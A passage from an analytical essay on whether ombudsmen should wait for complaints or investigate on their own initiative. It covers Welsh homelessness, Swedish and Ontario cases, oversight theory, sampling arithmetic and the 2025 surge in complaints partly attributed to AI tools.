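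The requirement of reasonable suspicion in Wales and Northern Ireland can also keep an ombudsman from investigating early, because the errors will often have begun by the time there is enough evidence to meet it.

### Homelessness in Wales

The Welsh ombudsman's first own-initiative investigation, under Nick Bennett, concerned people who are homeless or at risk of it, a group that seldom complains. Councils in Wales must assess these people and decide what help they owe them. Anyone who disagrees with the decision has 21 days to ask the council for a review, and can then appeal to a court only on a point of law. Legal aid for an appeal is hard to get.

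*Homelessness Reviewed* (2021), by the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, gives Bennett's reasons for investigating. Councils had helped more than 31,000 households with homelessness in 2018–19, yet his office received "very few complaints about homelessness". The Ombudsman Association instead says there were none. Bennett thought people might not know their rights or might be unable to use them.

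He also had firmer evidence. In some councils, reviewers had overturned a high proportion of challenged decisions year after year. This makes the inquiry a weaker example of finding a fault without complaints, because many homeless people had objected, though to the council and not to the ombudsman.

Bennett also treated low numbers of reviews in other councils as suspicious, since people there might not have known they could ask for one. That may be right, but an ombudsman who is suspicious of both many successful challenges and few challenges could justify an investigation almost anywhere. The overturned decisions are better grounds for investigating, because the councils' own reviewers had concluded that they should not stand.

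The investigation covered three of the 22 Welsh councils: Cardiff, Carmarthenshire and Wrexham. Bennett judged that examining all of them during the pandemic would be impractical. He issued the proposal in November 2020 and published the report in October 2021. His investigators took evidence from council officers and read a sample of case files. They also heard from caseworkers at the housing charity Shelter Cymru and from former homelessness clients.

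They found in the files that officers often had the relevant information but did not use it. Councils had housed victims of domestic abuse near the perpetrators. One elderly woman had left home after learning that her husband had been accused of child abuse. He refused to leave, and the council decided that she had made herself intentionally homeless. She had been staying on other people's sofas for several months. A reviewer later overturned the decision.

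Many of the plans meant to set out each person's housing needs were generic. Some officers told people to request a review when a call to another department could have settled the matter. Reviews could take up to 56 days, and some took longer. One took five months, and the reviewer then overturned the decision. Bennett concluded that the failure to consider relevant information, the generic plans and the unnecessary reviews each amounted to systemic maladministration.

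His investigation also helps explain the lack of complaints. The councils told people about their right to a review, but not always in a way they could use. Clients who commented on letters from councils across Wales said the letters did not tell them who could help. One wrote that, since the council had already refused to help, "asking for your help in a review may be futile".

The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' press release, *Ombudsman publishes his first ever own initiative investigation* (2021), warned of "grave injustice", but the report itself is more measured. Bennett found that the three councils generally met their statutory duties, and he praised their work during the pandemic. He gives examples of each fault from the files but does not count how many files contained it, so readers cannot tell how common each fault was.

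The files were also imperfect evidence. Many of Carmarthenshire's were substantially incomplete. Bennett found no sign in any council's files that officers had considered human rights. Wrexham replied that its staff did consider them in their daily work, for instance by providing halal food in hotels, but had not written this down.

Complaints in England had exposed some of the same faults. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Councils “all too often” failing in duties to prevent homelessness, says Ombudsman*, the local government ombudsman received 372 complaints about homelessness in 2021–22, carried out 126 investigations and upheld 75 per cent of them. Some councils had not issued personalised housing plans, and others had not considered what support a person needed.

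England has roughly eighteen times as many people as Wales, so at the English rate the Welsh ombudsman would receive about 20 such complaints a year. That could suggest that something was wrong with homelessness services. But with less than one complaint per council, an ombudsman relying on complaints would struggle to tell whether a particular council kept making the same mistake.

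## The case for letting complaints lead

Supporters of complaint-driven review think ombudsmen should normally investigate only after an affected person complains, as England's local government ombudsman did on homelessness. British governments have repeatedly taken this view, and many Australian ombudsmen have largely followed it by choice, although they are allowed to investigate without a complaint.

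Supporters of letting complaints lead can accept that complaints miss some errors. They argue that an office with few staff does more good if it starts with people who say an authority has harmed them.

### What a complaint gives the investigator

A complaint gives the ombudsman a particular decision to examine and a person who may need a remedy. Under the Cabinet Office's *Draft Public Service Ombudsman Bill* (2016), a British government plan to merge the main English offices, the ombudsman would have had to establish whether the authority was at fault and, if so, whether the complainant suffered injustice or hardship as a result. Normally the authority would already have had a chance to answer the complaint, so the investigator would have started with both sides of the dispute.

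Injustice is often hard to establish without a complainant. In Northern Ireland, Kelly could not say how many wrong refusals of disability benefit had resulted from missing evidence. In a single claimant's case, an investigator can read the missing doctor's letter and judge whether it would have changed the decision. If so, the ombudsman can recommend that the authority remedy the injustice to that person.

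A complaint can also reveal a serious injustice that an ombudsman can recognise without sampling other files. Thomas Norling, one of Sweden's four ombudsmen, criticised a municipal committee over its handling of a disabled person's application for personal assistance. A court had ruled that the person was entitled to help and had sent the case back so that the committee could decide how much. The committee rejected the application again, on different grounds. The person waited almost four years for a final decision.

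Complainants can be mistaken, as some of those who reported fraud to the Ontario lottery probably were. But an ombudsman can usually dismiss a mistaken complaint quickly, whereas a large inquiry based on a mistaken suspicion may occupy a team for months.

The draft bill also partly addressed the problem of people who cannot complain. If someone had died, or could neither complain nor authorise another person to do so, the ombudsman could have accepted a complaint from anyone he or she considered appropriate. A friend could have complained for a care-home resident with dementia, for example. This would not have helped people in places like the Finnish ferry cells, who may have no friend who knows what happened.

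### Staff, politics and other watchdogs

Even the IOI, whose guide encourages own-initiative investigations, accepts that they can be "very resource and time intensive". McCaffrey quotes a 2005 book, *Law and Government in Australia*, which says Australian ombudsmen used the power infrequently, partly because they thought their limited resources should go to people who had already complained. It seems unfair to make those people wait longer for an inquiry that may not help anyone else.

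How much systemic investigations displace complaints depends on whether the office can turn complaints away. Jääskeläinen's office in Finland cannot, so complaints there take staff away from systemic investigations. An ombudsman who can decline complaints could reject more of them to make time for a favoured project.

The other reason in the Australian book was political. Ombudsmen did not want to end up "second-guessing the government". Suppose an ombudsman decides, shortly before an election, to investigate how a government houses asylum seekers. Even if the evidence justifies it, the government's supporters will ask why the ombudsman chose that subject and that moment. An ombudsman who has received complaints can reply that people asked for an investigation. This protection matters because ombudsmen can only make recommendations and need politicians of every party to take them seriously.

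Complaints limit the ombudsman's discretion, but the ombudsman may still decide which ones to pursue and how far, and campaigners can encourage people to complain about a political cause. But an ombudsman who looks beyond complaints may end up following journalists' priorities. The IOI reports that the media are the most common source of topics for own-initiative investigations.

An ombudsman who opens investigations without a complaint also risks repeating other watchdogs' work. Auditors, inspectors and regulators already search for faults without waiting for complaints. In Sweden, for example, the National Audit Office examines how efficiently the government spends money. If an ombudsman starts a general inquiry into hospitals, staff may have to supply the same records to several bodies and then reconcile their recommendations. Inspectors seldom settle individual patients' grievances, so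 an ombudsman who concentrates on grievances is less likely to duplicate their work.

This argument works only where the other bodies do their jobs, and they had overlooked the Finnish ferry cells.

Extra investigations may also change how officials behave. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, an economic study that uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. Complaints can cause the same worry, however, so this is a reason for fewer investigations, whether or not they start with a complaint.

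### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known theoretical argument for relying on complaints comes from American political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that Congress, which seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies, was supervising them in a way that took less effort.

Magazinnik (2020) summarises the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of university lecture slides. In what McCubbins and Schwartz called "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading agencies' documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for them. For instance, Congress can give people access to information or the right to challenge an agency's decision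 in court.

The theory makes three assumptions. First, Congress can choose between these two kinds of oversight, and patrols are costly. Second, its members want to be re-elected, so they try to claim credit and avoid blame. Third, agencies act on behalf of Congress, which delegates work to them and can correct them.

A member who goes on patrol will spend much of the time examining decisions that don't bother any voters. Waiting for an alarm lets the member concentrate on problems that constituents care about and take credit for solving them, while other people do most of the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators would prefer alarms. They also concluded that legislators would still carry out oversight, since alarms made it politically useful and almost effortless.

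Later research partly supports them. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. The variety suggests that a choice between alarms and patrols is too simple.

The main criticism in Magazinnik's slides concerns the assumption that agencies act as obedient agents. Rachel Potter argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that agencies respond strategically to the procedures Congress sets, and often have the advantage of moving first. In her example, the health-care law passed under President Obama ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether women would have to pay for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services settled that in a rule, so anyone who objected had to challenge a policy already in place.

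An agency with this much influence over procedure may also affect how easily people can raise an alarm. Ombudsmen have the same problem, because the authority that people would complain about usually writes the letter explaining how to object, and it may not explain this well, as happened with the Welsh councils.

An alarm is also useless if nobody responds. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew much less about when individual legislators intervene than about the rules for controlling agencies. A decade after the original article, McCubbins returned to the subject in *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), which noted that some scholars simply assumed officials would mislead legislators, while others assumed oversight was enough to deal with this. An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on whether a legislator can learn anything reliable from it, because the people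 who raise it have their own interests.

For ombudsmen, the more serious difficulty is that the theory explains what legislators prefer, which may differ from what finds the most errors. A member of Congress who wants votes can rationally ignore an error that harms people who neither vote nor complain. An ombudsman does not need votes and so does not have that reason to ignore it. The theory's point about cost does apply to ombudsmen, because complainants do some of the searching for free, and an office that ignores them must pay its own staff to do it.

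### Why British governments withheld the power

The system Britain set up in 1967 was close to a pure fire alarm. Gordon (2014), in *Better to Serve the Public*, a review for the British government, explains that the report first proposing the office expected people to have direct access to it after five years. The government rejected this and required every complaint to go through a member of Parliament. *Chapter 13 Guidance on answering the pop quizzes*, an Oxford University Press study aid for law students, describes the rule as a way of validating and enhancing MPs' traditional role in investigating grievances.

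An ombudsman who chose what to investigate would have fitted awkwardly into this arrangement. Gordon suggested that earlier reluctance to grant this power may have come from a fear of altering "the fundamental constitutional position of the ombudsman". Other concerns were staffing and the risk of letting a single office-holder use the power without proper checks.

In April 2014 the House of Commons committee that scrutinised the ombudsman proposed letting her investigate problems in government departments, agencies and the health service on her own initiative (UK Parliament, *MPs demand "outdated" PHSO is transformed into a "people's ombudsman"*, 2014). The ombudsman's office wanted this power too. It told the committee that not having the power made it less able to give early warning of problems or to reach the people least likely to complain.

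That October, Gordon agreed with the committee but recommended safeguards. The ombudsman would publish a general policy on own-initiative investigations and record the reasons for each one, including why another watchdog was not better placed to act. The ombudsman's board would have to approve each proposal after considering the views of the body to be investigated, and Parliament would receive a report on the decision.

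He also thought the power would take up little of the ombudsman's caseload. Own-initiative investigations made up 3 per cent of the European Ombudsman's cases and 1 per cent of those in Sweden. But a single systemic investigation may take as much work as a great many complaints, so an office could spend a large part of its budget on 3 per cent of its cases.

The UK government consulted the public in 2015 and received 158 responses. Some respondents wanted the proposed Public Service Ombudsman (PSO) to have the power to investigate without a complaint, with or without restrictions. Others thought the existing powers were sufficient, or feared duplication and confusion. In its reply, *A Public Service Ombudsman* (Cabinet Office, 2015), the government said it understood the attraction of own-initiative investigations but refused to allow them because they might "detract from PSO's role in putting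 things right for the individual citizen".

That is a reasonable concern, but the government did not estimate the risk or explain why Gordon's safeguards would fail to control it. As a compromise, its reply proposed that the new ombudsman could widen an investigation of one person's complaint if similar maladministration elsewhere might have harmed other people.

The Cabinet Office put this into its draft bill in December 2016. The first clause defined the ombudsman's role as investigating complaints, and clause 13 allowed the ombudsman to widen an investigation if four conditions were met. The ombudsman could also have begun or continued an investigation after the complainant withdrew. A single complaint could therefore have led to a wider investigation, but the ombudsman could not have started one without a complaint.

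The government never introduced the bill in Parliament. The committee's successor repeated the call for own-initiative powers in May 2022, and the government again ruled out large-scale reform, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government rules out wide-scale Ombudsman reform in response to select committee report*.

### Widening an investigation in Sweden

Many ombudsmen with the full power already work much as the British compromise envisaged. When Ireland's ombudsman defended her nursing-home inquiry, she still described individual complaints as her "core business" and as the basis for looking at wider problems. According to the Australian book McCaffrey quotes, ombudsmen often took up a systemic problem after a complaint had revealed it.

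A more moderate case for complaints is that they tell the ombudsman where to look, and the ombudsman then uses the office's legal powers to find out how far the problem extends.

In Sweden, complaints prompted more than 99 per cent of supervisory cases in 2025, although the Parliamentary Ombudsmen are free to open cases without a complaint. They decided to open twice as many "initiatives", their term for own-initiative investigations, that year as in 2024. This increase is compatible with the small share because the office's figures imply that it received roughly 15,000 complaints, so even less than 1 per cent of cases could amount to more than a hundred initiatives.

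The 99 per cent figure is also too high as a measure of how far complaints direct the work, because one series of inspections can take far longer than a complaint that staff quickly close. In 2025 the ombudsmen inspected more places than the year before. Erik Nymansson visited four forensic psychiatric clinics and four general ones, and his colleague Katarina Påhlsson published two reports on the risks of making prisoners share cells.

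The Swedish figures provide some evidence against the British government's fear about staff. While initiatives doubled and complaints rose by about a third, the average time for a "referred" case fell from 346 days to 306. Nymansson credits changes in working methods, such as letting legal experts make some decisions. The initiatives did not prevent this improvement, though the wait might have fallen further without them.

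Widening an investigation can show whether individual complaints reflect a general problem. In 2024 several people complained that they had difficulty reaching the Swedish Enforcement Authority, which collects unpaid debts, by telephone. Each of them might have called on a bad day. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen decided to investigate and asked the authority to comment on the matter generally, according to *Severe criticism of the Swedish Enforcement Authority for shortcomings in accessibility* (2025).

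The investigation found that the authority received about 1.5 million calls that year and left more than half of them unanswered. In June 2025 the ombudsman severely criticised the authority and sent the decision to the government. The complaints had suggested a problem, but a handful of them could never have shown that it affected more than 750,000 calls. Fewer people than that were probably affected, since anyone who cannot get through is likely to try again.

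This investigation was unusually easy to widen because the calls had been counted. Widening one is much harder when an authority keeps poor records, as the Ontario lottery did. Since 2022 the Swedish ombudsmen had already criticised the Pensions Agency, the Public Employment Service and two unemployment insurance funds over similar telephone failings. After the second or third case, they arguably had good reason to check every authority that relies on telephone calls, without waiting for further complaints.

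A widened investigation can also change the ombudsman's view of who is responsible. Someone complained that Hälsingland District Court was taking too long over a case, and the delay was bad enough that Nymansson would normally have criticised the judges. But the court had only two of the seven judges it should have had. It had advertised for judges eight times in three years, and no one qualified for a permanent post had applied.

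Nymansson also examined the records of the board that proposes new judges. Across Sweden, 27 advertised posts (31 per cent) went unfilled in 2022, and 46 (half) in 2024. He did not criticise the judges in Hälsingland, but drew attention to the shortage in his annual report. An investigator who had considered only the complainant's file might have blamed two overworked people for a national problem.

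Norling's work on disability support shows where this approach becomes less reliable. Complaints about how municipalities handled such cases had more than doubled in ten years, so he looked more closely and found recurring procedural mistakes. Some municipalities had taken far too long to handle cases, and others had overlooked disabled people's right to influence decisions about their own support. But he had reviewed only some municipalities, so he could not tell whether the rest made the same mistakes. He plans to keep monitoring them.

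## Which errors complaints reveal and which they miss

Complaints are a poor guide to how common an error is, as Norling found with disability support. A very rare error can lead to complaints if the people it harms notice it, object to it and know where to report it, but a common error that nobody can see may lead to none.

How much an ombudsman misses depends on how many wronged people complain and whether those who don't complain have suffered the same kinds of error.

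### Who complains

Strömberg's *JO-undersökningen 1964-1972*, a dataset from the University of Gothenburg, covers 1,081 cases that Sweden's ombudsmen handled in 1964, 1968 and 1972. It records who complained, about what and against whom, how long each case took and what the ombudsman decided. It includes both complaints and own-initiative cases, so researchers can compare the two.

Even a perfect record of an ombudsman's cases leaves out everyone who was wronged but didn't complain. To count them, a researcher would have to survey people who had dealt with an authority, whether or not they complained, and then check how the authority had treated them. The check is essential because people can report only the errors they noticed.

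Without such a study, the best clues come from cases where somebody happened to count the errors. Several people complained about the 750,000 or more calls that the Swedish Enforcement Authority left unanswered in 2024. Even 100 complaints would have been one for every 7,500 unanswered calls. The share of errors that lead to complaints can evidently be tiny, although someone who loses a disability benefit is surely more likely to complain than someone with a grievance as minor as an unanswered call.

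Prisoners generally do complain, in Finland and elsewhere. *A Decade of Promoting Fairness* (Dubé, 2026), Dubé's final report as Ontario's ombudsman, reports a record 6,870 cases about correctional services in 2024–25, 55 per cent more than the year before. In Sweden, prisons and probation also draw more complaints than any other area, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen.

Some prisoners may still have good reason to keep quiet. The Swedish ombudsman Katarina Påhlsson found that inmates had been reported for trying to exert "undue influence" when, in her opinion, they were expressing legitimate dissatisfaction or trying to exercise their rights. Anyone who had seen this happen might hesitate to complain. The Swedish prison service estimates that a significant number of threats and assaults among inmates go unreported.

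People who have guardians are a better example of a silent group. Påhlsson receives few complaints about chief guardians, the local officials who supervise the people appointed to look after someone else's rights and finances. A person who needs a guardian may depend on that guardian to write letters, including complaints about the guardian. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that guardianship is working well, and Påhlsson has recently paid particular attention to how chief guardians check that guardians are suitable.

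Whether an error leads to a complaint also depends largely on whether someone else will speak up for the person affected. Dubé describes seven people with developmental disabilities who spent months or years in Ontario hospitals, sometimes in restraints, because they had nowhere else to live. His office often heard from individuals and families who could not get suitable housing or support. The office would have much more difficulty finding a person with the same disability and no family.

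A single complaint can still reveal a systematic flaw if it concerns a routine practice. While dealing with complaints about psychiatric care, Erik Nymansson found that a Swedish hospital had routinely carried out unlawful body searches of patients. He could have discovered this even if most of those patients had not complained.

Many complaints in the European Union come from people who already know how to challenge an institution. Transparency and accountability accounted for 38 per cent of the inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The complainants included journalists whose document requests the European Commission had refused. A journalist knows at once that a request has failed and can easily find out where to complain. The 38 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that secrecy is the most common fault in EU administration.

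Other faults have no obvious victim to complain about them. If a senior official leaves an EU agency for a company it deals with, the public may be harmed without any one person being able to show it. Teresa Anjinho, who became European Ombudsman in February 2025, investigated these moves in her first own-initiative inquiry, which examined 54 cases at 15 agencies. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (2026) reports that seven agencies had rules on conflicts of interest after board members left, and only four checked whether former staff obeyed restrictions on their later work.

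### Publicity and the Ontario property-tax inquiry

The number of complaints also depends on how many people know they can complain. The clearest example is the office that received 3,500 new complaints within four weeks of announcing an inquiry into property taxes. The IOI does not name the office, but it was almost certainly Ontario's, because *Getting It Right* (Marin, 2006) describes a nearly identical response in 2005.

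That inquiry concerned the Municipal Property Assessment Corporation (MPAC), which estimates the value of more than 4.4 million properties so that municipalities can divide the property tax among their owners. From January to October 2005, the ombudsman's office received 75 complaints about MPAC. On 17 October, Marin said at a press conference in Ottawa that the growing number of complaints had led him to investigate (Ombudsman Ontario's *Ombudsman announces MPAC transparency and integrity investigation*, 2005), and he invited the public to contribute. Over the next few months, 3,720 property owners complained.

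If 3,500 people wrote in the first four weeks, complaints were arriving at more than 400 times the earlier rate. Publicity must explain most of the increase, because MPAC's work had obviously not worsened that much. Some owners may also have been reacting to new assessments, since the 2006 tax used property values from January 2005 instead of June 2003.

In a smaller, later example from the same office, Marin had received 71 complaints about slow disability benefits when he told the ministry on 1 March 2006 that he was investigating the delays. On 15 March the *Toronto Star* published the story of Lyndsay Aukema, a severely disabled young woman whose application had taken eight months. Another 35 complaints arrived by the end of the month, according to Ombudsman Ontario's *2005–2006 Annual Report* (2006).

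Complaint numbers can also rise and fall with the amount of harm. Complaints about Ontario's Registrar General, which issues birth certificates, fell from 1,309 in one financial year to 697 in the next as the office reduced its delays. People know when a birth certificate is late, so shorter delays should lead to fewer complaints, though fading press interest could also reduce them.

Marin questioned MPAC's own surveys, which showed satisfied customers, because no other agency had drawn so many complaints to his office so quickly. But the 3,720 complaints amounted to fewer than one for every 1,000 properties, so most owners could have been satisfied while several thousand had a legitimate grievance.

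The first 75 complaints were probably more useful than the thousands that followed. Most of them described how owners had persuaded MPAC or a tribunal to reduce an assessment, only for MPAC to ignore the reduction in later years. In June 2005 someone working in the assessment system reported the same fault to the ombudsman's office, and Marin ordered a preliminary investigation. He had identified the problem before most of the complainants heard about the inquiry.

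These owners could see the error because they had something to compare it with. One man, whom Marin calls John Doe, bought a flat in Toronto for $503,000 on 29 June 2001. MPAC valued it at $617,000 as of the following day. It agreed to reduce the figure, then raised the assessment again the next year. MPAC reduced it a second time, but nobody recorded the reason, and his 2005 assessment went up once more.

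Most owners have no recent sale or tribunal decision to rely on. MPAC valued more than 85 per cent of properties with a statistical model, which estimates how features such as location, size and age affect the price. If the model had overvalued one type of house by 5 per cent, an owner would have struggled to notice the error, let alone prove it. MPAC itself treated a successful appeal as a sign that its system had failed only if the difference was more than 7.5 per cent. An investigator would have had to compare many assessments with sale prices to find such an error.

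Complaints about assessments are also one-sided. An owner whose property MPAC has undervalued has no reason to object, although other owners then pay more than their share of the tax. Ombudsman Ontario describes how MPAC audited its own property inspections in late 2004 and early 2005 and found missing data and, in some cases, structures that nobody had assessed. Few of the owners who benefited would have reported those mistakes.

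### How many files an investigator needs

An invented example helps show when reading files works better than waiting for complaints. Suppose an authority decides a million cases a year and a flaw affects 1 in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 people. If 1 per cent of those people complain, the ombudsman receives 10 complaints about the flaw, along with about 2,000 about other matters.

Now suppose that the ombudsman draws a random sample of 3,000 files. Let *p* be the proportion of cases with the flaw and *n* the number of files. The chance that one file is free of the flaw is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one instance is therefore:

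1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

The sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing the flaw. For the same chance of finding any rare flaw, an investigator needs about 3 ÷ *p* files, where *p* is the share of files with the flaw, provided that the investigator will recognise it.

The complaints still contain more instances of the flaw than the sample does, ten compared with an average of three. The instances are also easier to find among the complaints, because about 1 in 200 complaints concerns the flaw, compared with 1 in 1,000 files. However common the flaw is, complaints supply more instances whenever the share of affected people who complain (here 1 per cent) is larger than the share of all files that investigators read (here 0.3 per cent).

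The ten complaints reveal a pattern only if someone connects them. In an office with 20 caseworkers, most would see one or none, and anyone who saw one might reasonably take it for an isolated slip. If the office recorded the apparent cause of every complaint, it could find the pattern with far less work than reading 3,000 files.

A sample has the same problem to a lesser degree, because one faulty file doesn't establish a pattern either. The chance that the 3,000 files contain at least two instances is about 80 per cent. Investigators would need about 6,300 files for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least three. NIPSO analysed the claims of 100 people in its benefits inquiry. With a random sample of that size, a flaw would have to affect about 3 per cent of cases for investigators to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

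Sampling works much better than complaints when people can't see the flaw. If only 1 in 10,000 of those affected complains, the ombudsman can expect 0.1 complaints, which means about a 10 per cent chance of receiving any. The sample is as likely to contain the flaw as before. Investigators can also use the sample to estimate how common the flaw is, though three instances would give only a rough estimate, between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 340.

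Complaints are much better than file reviews at revealing a severe but extremely rare flaw. Suppose that in one case in a million, officials record a living pensioner as dead and stop her pension. Investigators would need to review about 3 million files, three years of the authority's work, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an instance. The pensioner will notice as soon as the money stops, and a few complaints like hers may be enough to show that the authority has a problem with its death records.

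The table compares the three flaws over one year. All the inputs are invented, including the pensioner's 50% chance of complaining to the ombudsman.

| Flaw among a million cases | People affected | Share who complain | Chance of at least one complaint | Chance that 3,000 random files contain an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly common and visible | 1,000 | 1% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| Fairly common but hidden | 1,000 | 0.01% | About 10% | 95% |
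| Very rare, severe and visible | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |

Over five years, the chance of at least one complaint about the stopped pensions rises to 97 per cent. An ombudsman who read 3,000 new files every year would still have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding a case.

The comparison depends most on the share of people who complain, which is the number ombudsmen are least likely to know. They can guess it reasonably well by asking what the affected person would see. Almost everyone notices when their pension stops, but a claimant cannot see that an official failed to open a letter.

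### Flaws that no single file can show

In the examples so far, an investigator could find the flaw by opening the right file, but some flaws appear only when someone compares groups of cases.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an authority approves 6 per cent of hardship grant applications from one group and 4 per cent from another, although the applicants' circumstances are equally bad. At the first group's rate, 20 more of every 1,000 applicants in the second group would receive a grant. Nobody can tell which 20 they are, and each of the 960 refusals may look reasonable because the authority refuses nearly everyone in both groups.

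Complaints are almost useless for detecting this difference in refusal rates. If 1 per cent of refused applicants complain, the ombudsman can expect 9.6 complaints per 1,000 applicants in the second group and 9.4 in the first. Any difference in how readily the two groups complain would obscure that gap. User feedback on AI models has the same limitation if each user sees only their own answers.

Statisticians have a standard way of working out how many cases such a comparison needs. The investigator first chooses a significance level, usually 5 per cent, which is the risk of finding a difference when none exists. The second choice is the power, usually 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it is real. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the calculation:

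*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The investigator needs about 1,860 cases from each group, or about 3,700 in total. On average, one group would include about 74 approvals and the other about 112. Smaller differences require many more cases. To distinguish 5 per cent from 6 per cent, the investigator would need more than 8,100 per group.

If the authority's database records each applicant's group and the outcome, a computer can compare every case without anyone reading a file. But many characteristics that matter for discrimination, such as ethnicity or disability, may be missing from the records. The ombudsman would then need to collect the information separately or guess it from names or addresses, which would introduce errors.

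The investigator must also think of the right comparison. An ombudsman who tests 20 groupings at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm even if the authority treats everyone equally. Complaints can help because a few applicants who suspect discrimination can tell the ombudsman which groups to compare, even though they can't prove it from their own refusals.

Even a real difference in approval rates doesn't prove unfairness, because the applicants may differ in ways that properly affect the decision. The invented example assumed they didn't. A real investigator would have to compare people in similar circumstances, and might need to read many of the files after all.

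### More complaints in 2025, some of them written with AI

Complaints to several ombudsmen rose sharply in 2025. The European Ombudsman had handled between 2,166 and 2,392 new complaints in each of the previous four years. In 2025 it handled 3,490, up 54 per cent from 2024. The office attributes the increase partly to people learning about it from AI tools, and thinks some complainants also used AI to help write their complaints.

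The office does not estimate how much of the increase AI caused. Organised campaigns contributed too, with mass complaints about the Middle East, European defence and Romania's annulled presidential election. The office also publicised its 30th anniversary that year, on social media and on a Strasbourg tram.

Most of the extra complaints did not help to find faults in EU administration. Complaints outside the ombudsman's mandate, which often didn't concern EU bodies, rose by 62 per cent to 2,249. Complaints within the mandate also rose, from 875 to 1,241, but many were "inadmissible" because they broke another rule, such as the requirement to approach the institution first. The number of inadmissible complaints rose by 86 per cent. The office partly blames inaccurate advice from AI tools, and found that many of the new cases named an institution that was not responsible for the problem.

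Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, to 492. The office opened about one extra inquiry for every 15 extra complaints, whereas in 2024 it opened roughly one for every five or six complaints. The lower rate may partly reflect a lack of staff. The Brussels Times reports that the team has around 75 people, and Anjinho told members of the European Parliament that there were limits to how far better internal processes could help. Her office is testing an AI system for tasks such as summarising long documents, but does not allow staff to use it to assess or prioritise complaints.

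The Swedish increase looks healthier. Complaints rose by about 32 per cent, or some 3,700, after rising 11 per cent the year before. The ombudsmen referred 488 cases for further investigation, up 25 per cent from 390, so the complaints that seemed to merit a closer look increased almost as fast as the total. Nymansson sees the long rise in complaints as positive in principle and hopes it shows that people trust the office.

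Part of the Swedish increase may reflect worse service. Complaints about the general courts had been stable at around 400 a year but reached about 700 in 2025. Nymansson thinks the shortage of judges may be one cause, and the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen saw no comparable rise in complaints about the administrative courts, which have no such shortage. If people were complaining more only because AI had made it easier, complaints about both kinds of court would probably have risen. But complaints also rose sharply about the police, schools, social services and migration, which a shortage of judges cannot explain.

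Denmark's ombudsman received about 7,100 complaints in 2025, the most in its history, according to the IOI's *DENMARK* (2026), a news item that gives no reason for the record. In the United States, complaints that the Portland City Ombudsman had authority to investigate also rose, from 469 to 617 in a year, or 32 per cent. The Portland counts exclude misdirected complaints, which make up much of the European figure.

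An ombudsman who watches for sudden increases in complaints now has to allow for this general growth. Swedish complaints about the police rose by just under 50 per cent, while all complaints rose by 32 per cent. Complaints about the police were therefore about 14 per cent higher than general growth alone would explain.

Norling cites complaints about disability support, which rose from 100 in 2015 to 239 in 2025. The same adjustment for general growth in complaints over the last two years lowers the 2025 figure to about 163, which is still a large increase.

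AI tools could also make complaints more representative by telling people about the ombudsman and helping those who find it hard to write. In the invented example, if 2 per cent of the affected people complained instead of 1 per cent, the ombudsman would receive 20 complaints about the flaw. But if complaints on other matters quadrupled to 8,000 at the same time, only 1 in 400 would concern the flaw, instead of 1 in 200. The ombudsman would then have better evidence of the flaw, but that evidence would be harder to find. Complaints drafted with the same tool might also be so similar that unrelated grievances look like a pattern.

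Since October 2025, the European office has reduced misdirected complaints by answering emailed complaints with a standard message that explains the ombudsman's mandate and directs people to an online form. The share of complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67 per cent in the first ten months of the year to 47 per cent in the last two. Staff redirected 459 emails this way and did not count them among the 3,490 complaints. Some senders presumably had no complaint that the ombudsman could investigate. Others may have had a valid complaint but given up at the form, so they don't appear in the complaint figures.

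## How ombudsmen choose what to investigate and whether their findings are sound

An ombudsman who can investigate without a complaint usually has far more possible subjects than staff can cover, and has to choose among them. The choice limits what the office can claim afterwards. If it mostly investigates problems that are already in the news, it may add little to what journalists have found. If it opens an inquiry only when it is nearly certain of finding fault, it will find fault nearly every time, so its rate of findings won't show how well public bodies work in general.

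### Where the topics come from

The IOI asked its members how they choose topics for own-initiative investigations. Seven of the 20 responding offices with the power to open such investigations named press releases or information in the media, which was the most common answer. Five said they considered whether a topic was in the public interest. Others mentioned inspections, charities, parliamentary committees, anonymous complaints and, in one country, a referral from the prime minister. The IOI counted offices, not investigations, so its survey does not measure what share of investigations began with a news story.

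News coverage can be a reasonable starting point for an investigation. Marin opened the Ontario lottery inquiry the day after a television broadcast, and then obtained records that the journalists could not get. But reporters often depend on someone who has noticed a problem and will talk about it, so an office that relies on news reports will tend to miss the same hidden errors as one that relies on complaints. Following the news can also rush an investigation. One office in the survey tries to finish while the topic is still relevant, and had recently completed an inquiry in three weeks, which leaves little time to read many files.

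Offices also gave the IOI examples of recent investigations, most often about immigrants' rights. Two offices had examined conditions in immigration detention centres. Detainees may find it hard to complain, so these offices were using the power for people it is meant to help. But immigration is also constantly in the news, and the survey cannot show which reason led the offices to investigate it.

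### Published criteria

The IOI suggests that an ombudsman choose topics using a written list of 11 questions and publish the list, as the ombudsman of Western Australia has done. Some of the questions are practical, such as whether the office could resolve the problem without an investigation or whether another watchdog is already looking at it. Others concern how serious the problem is, including how many people it may affect and whether it raises human rights issues.

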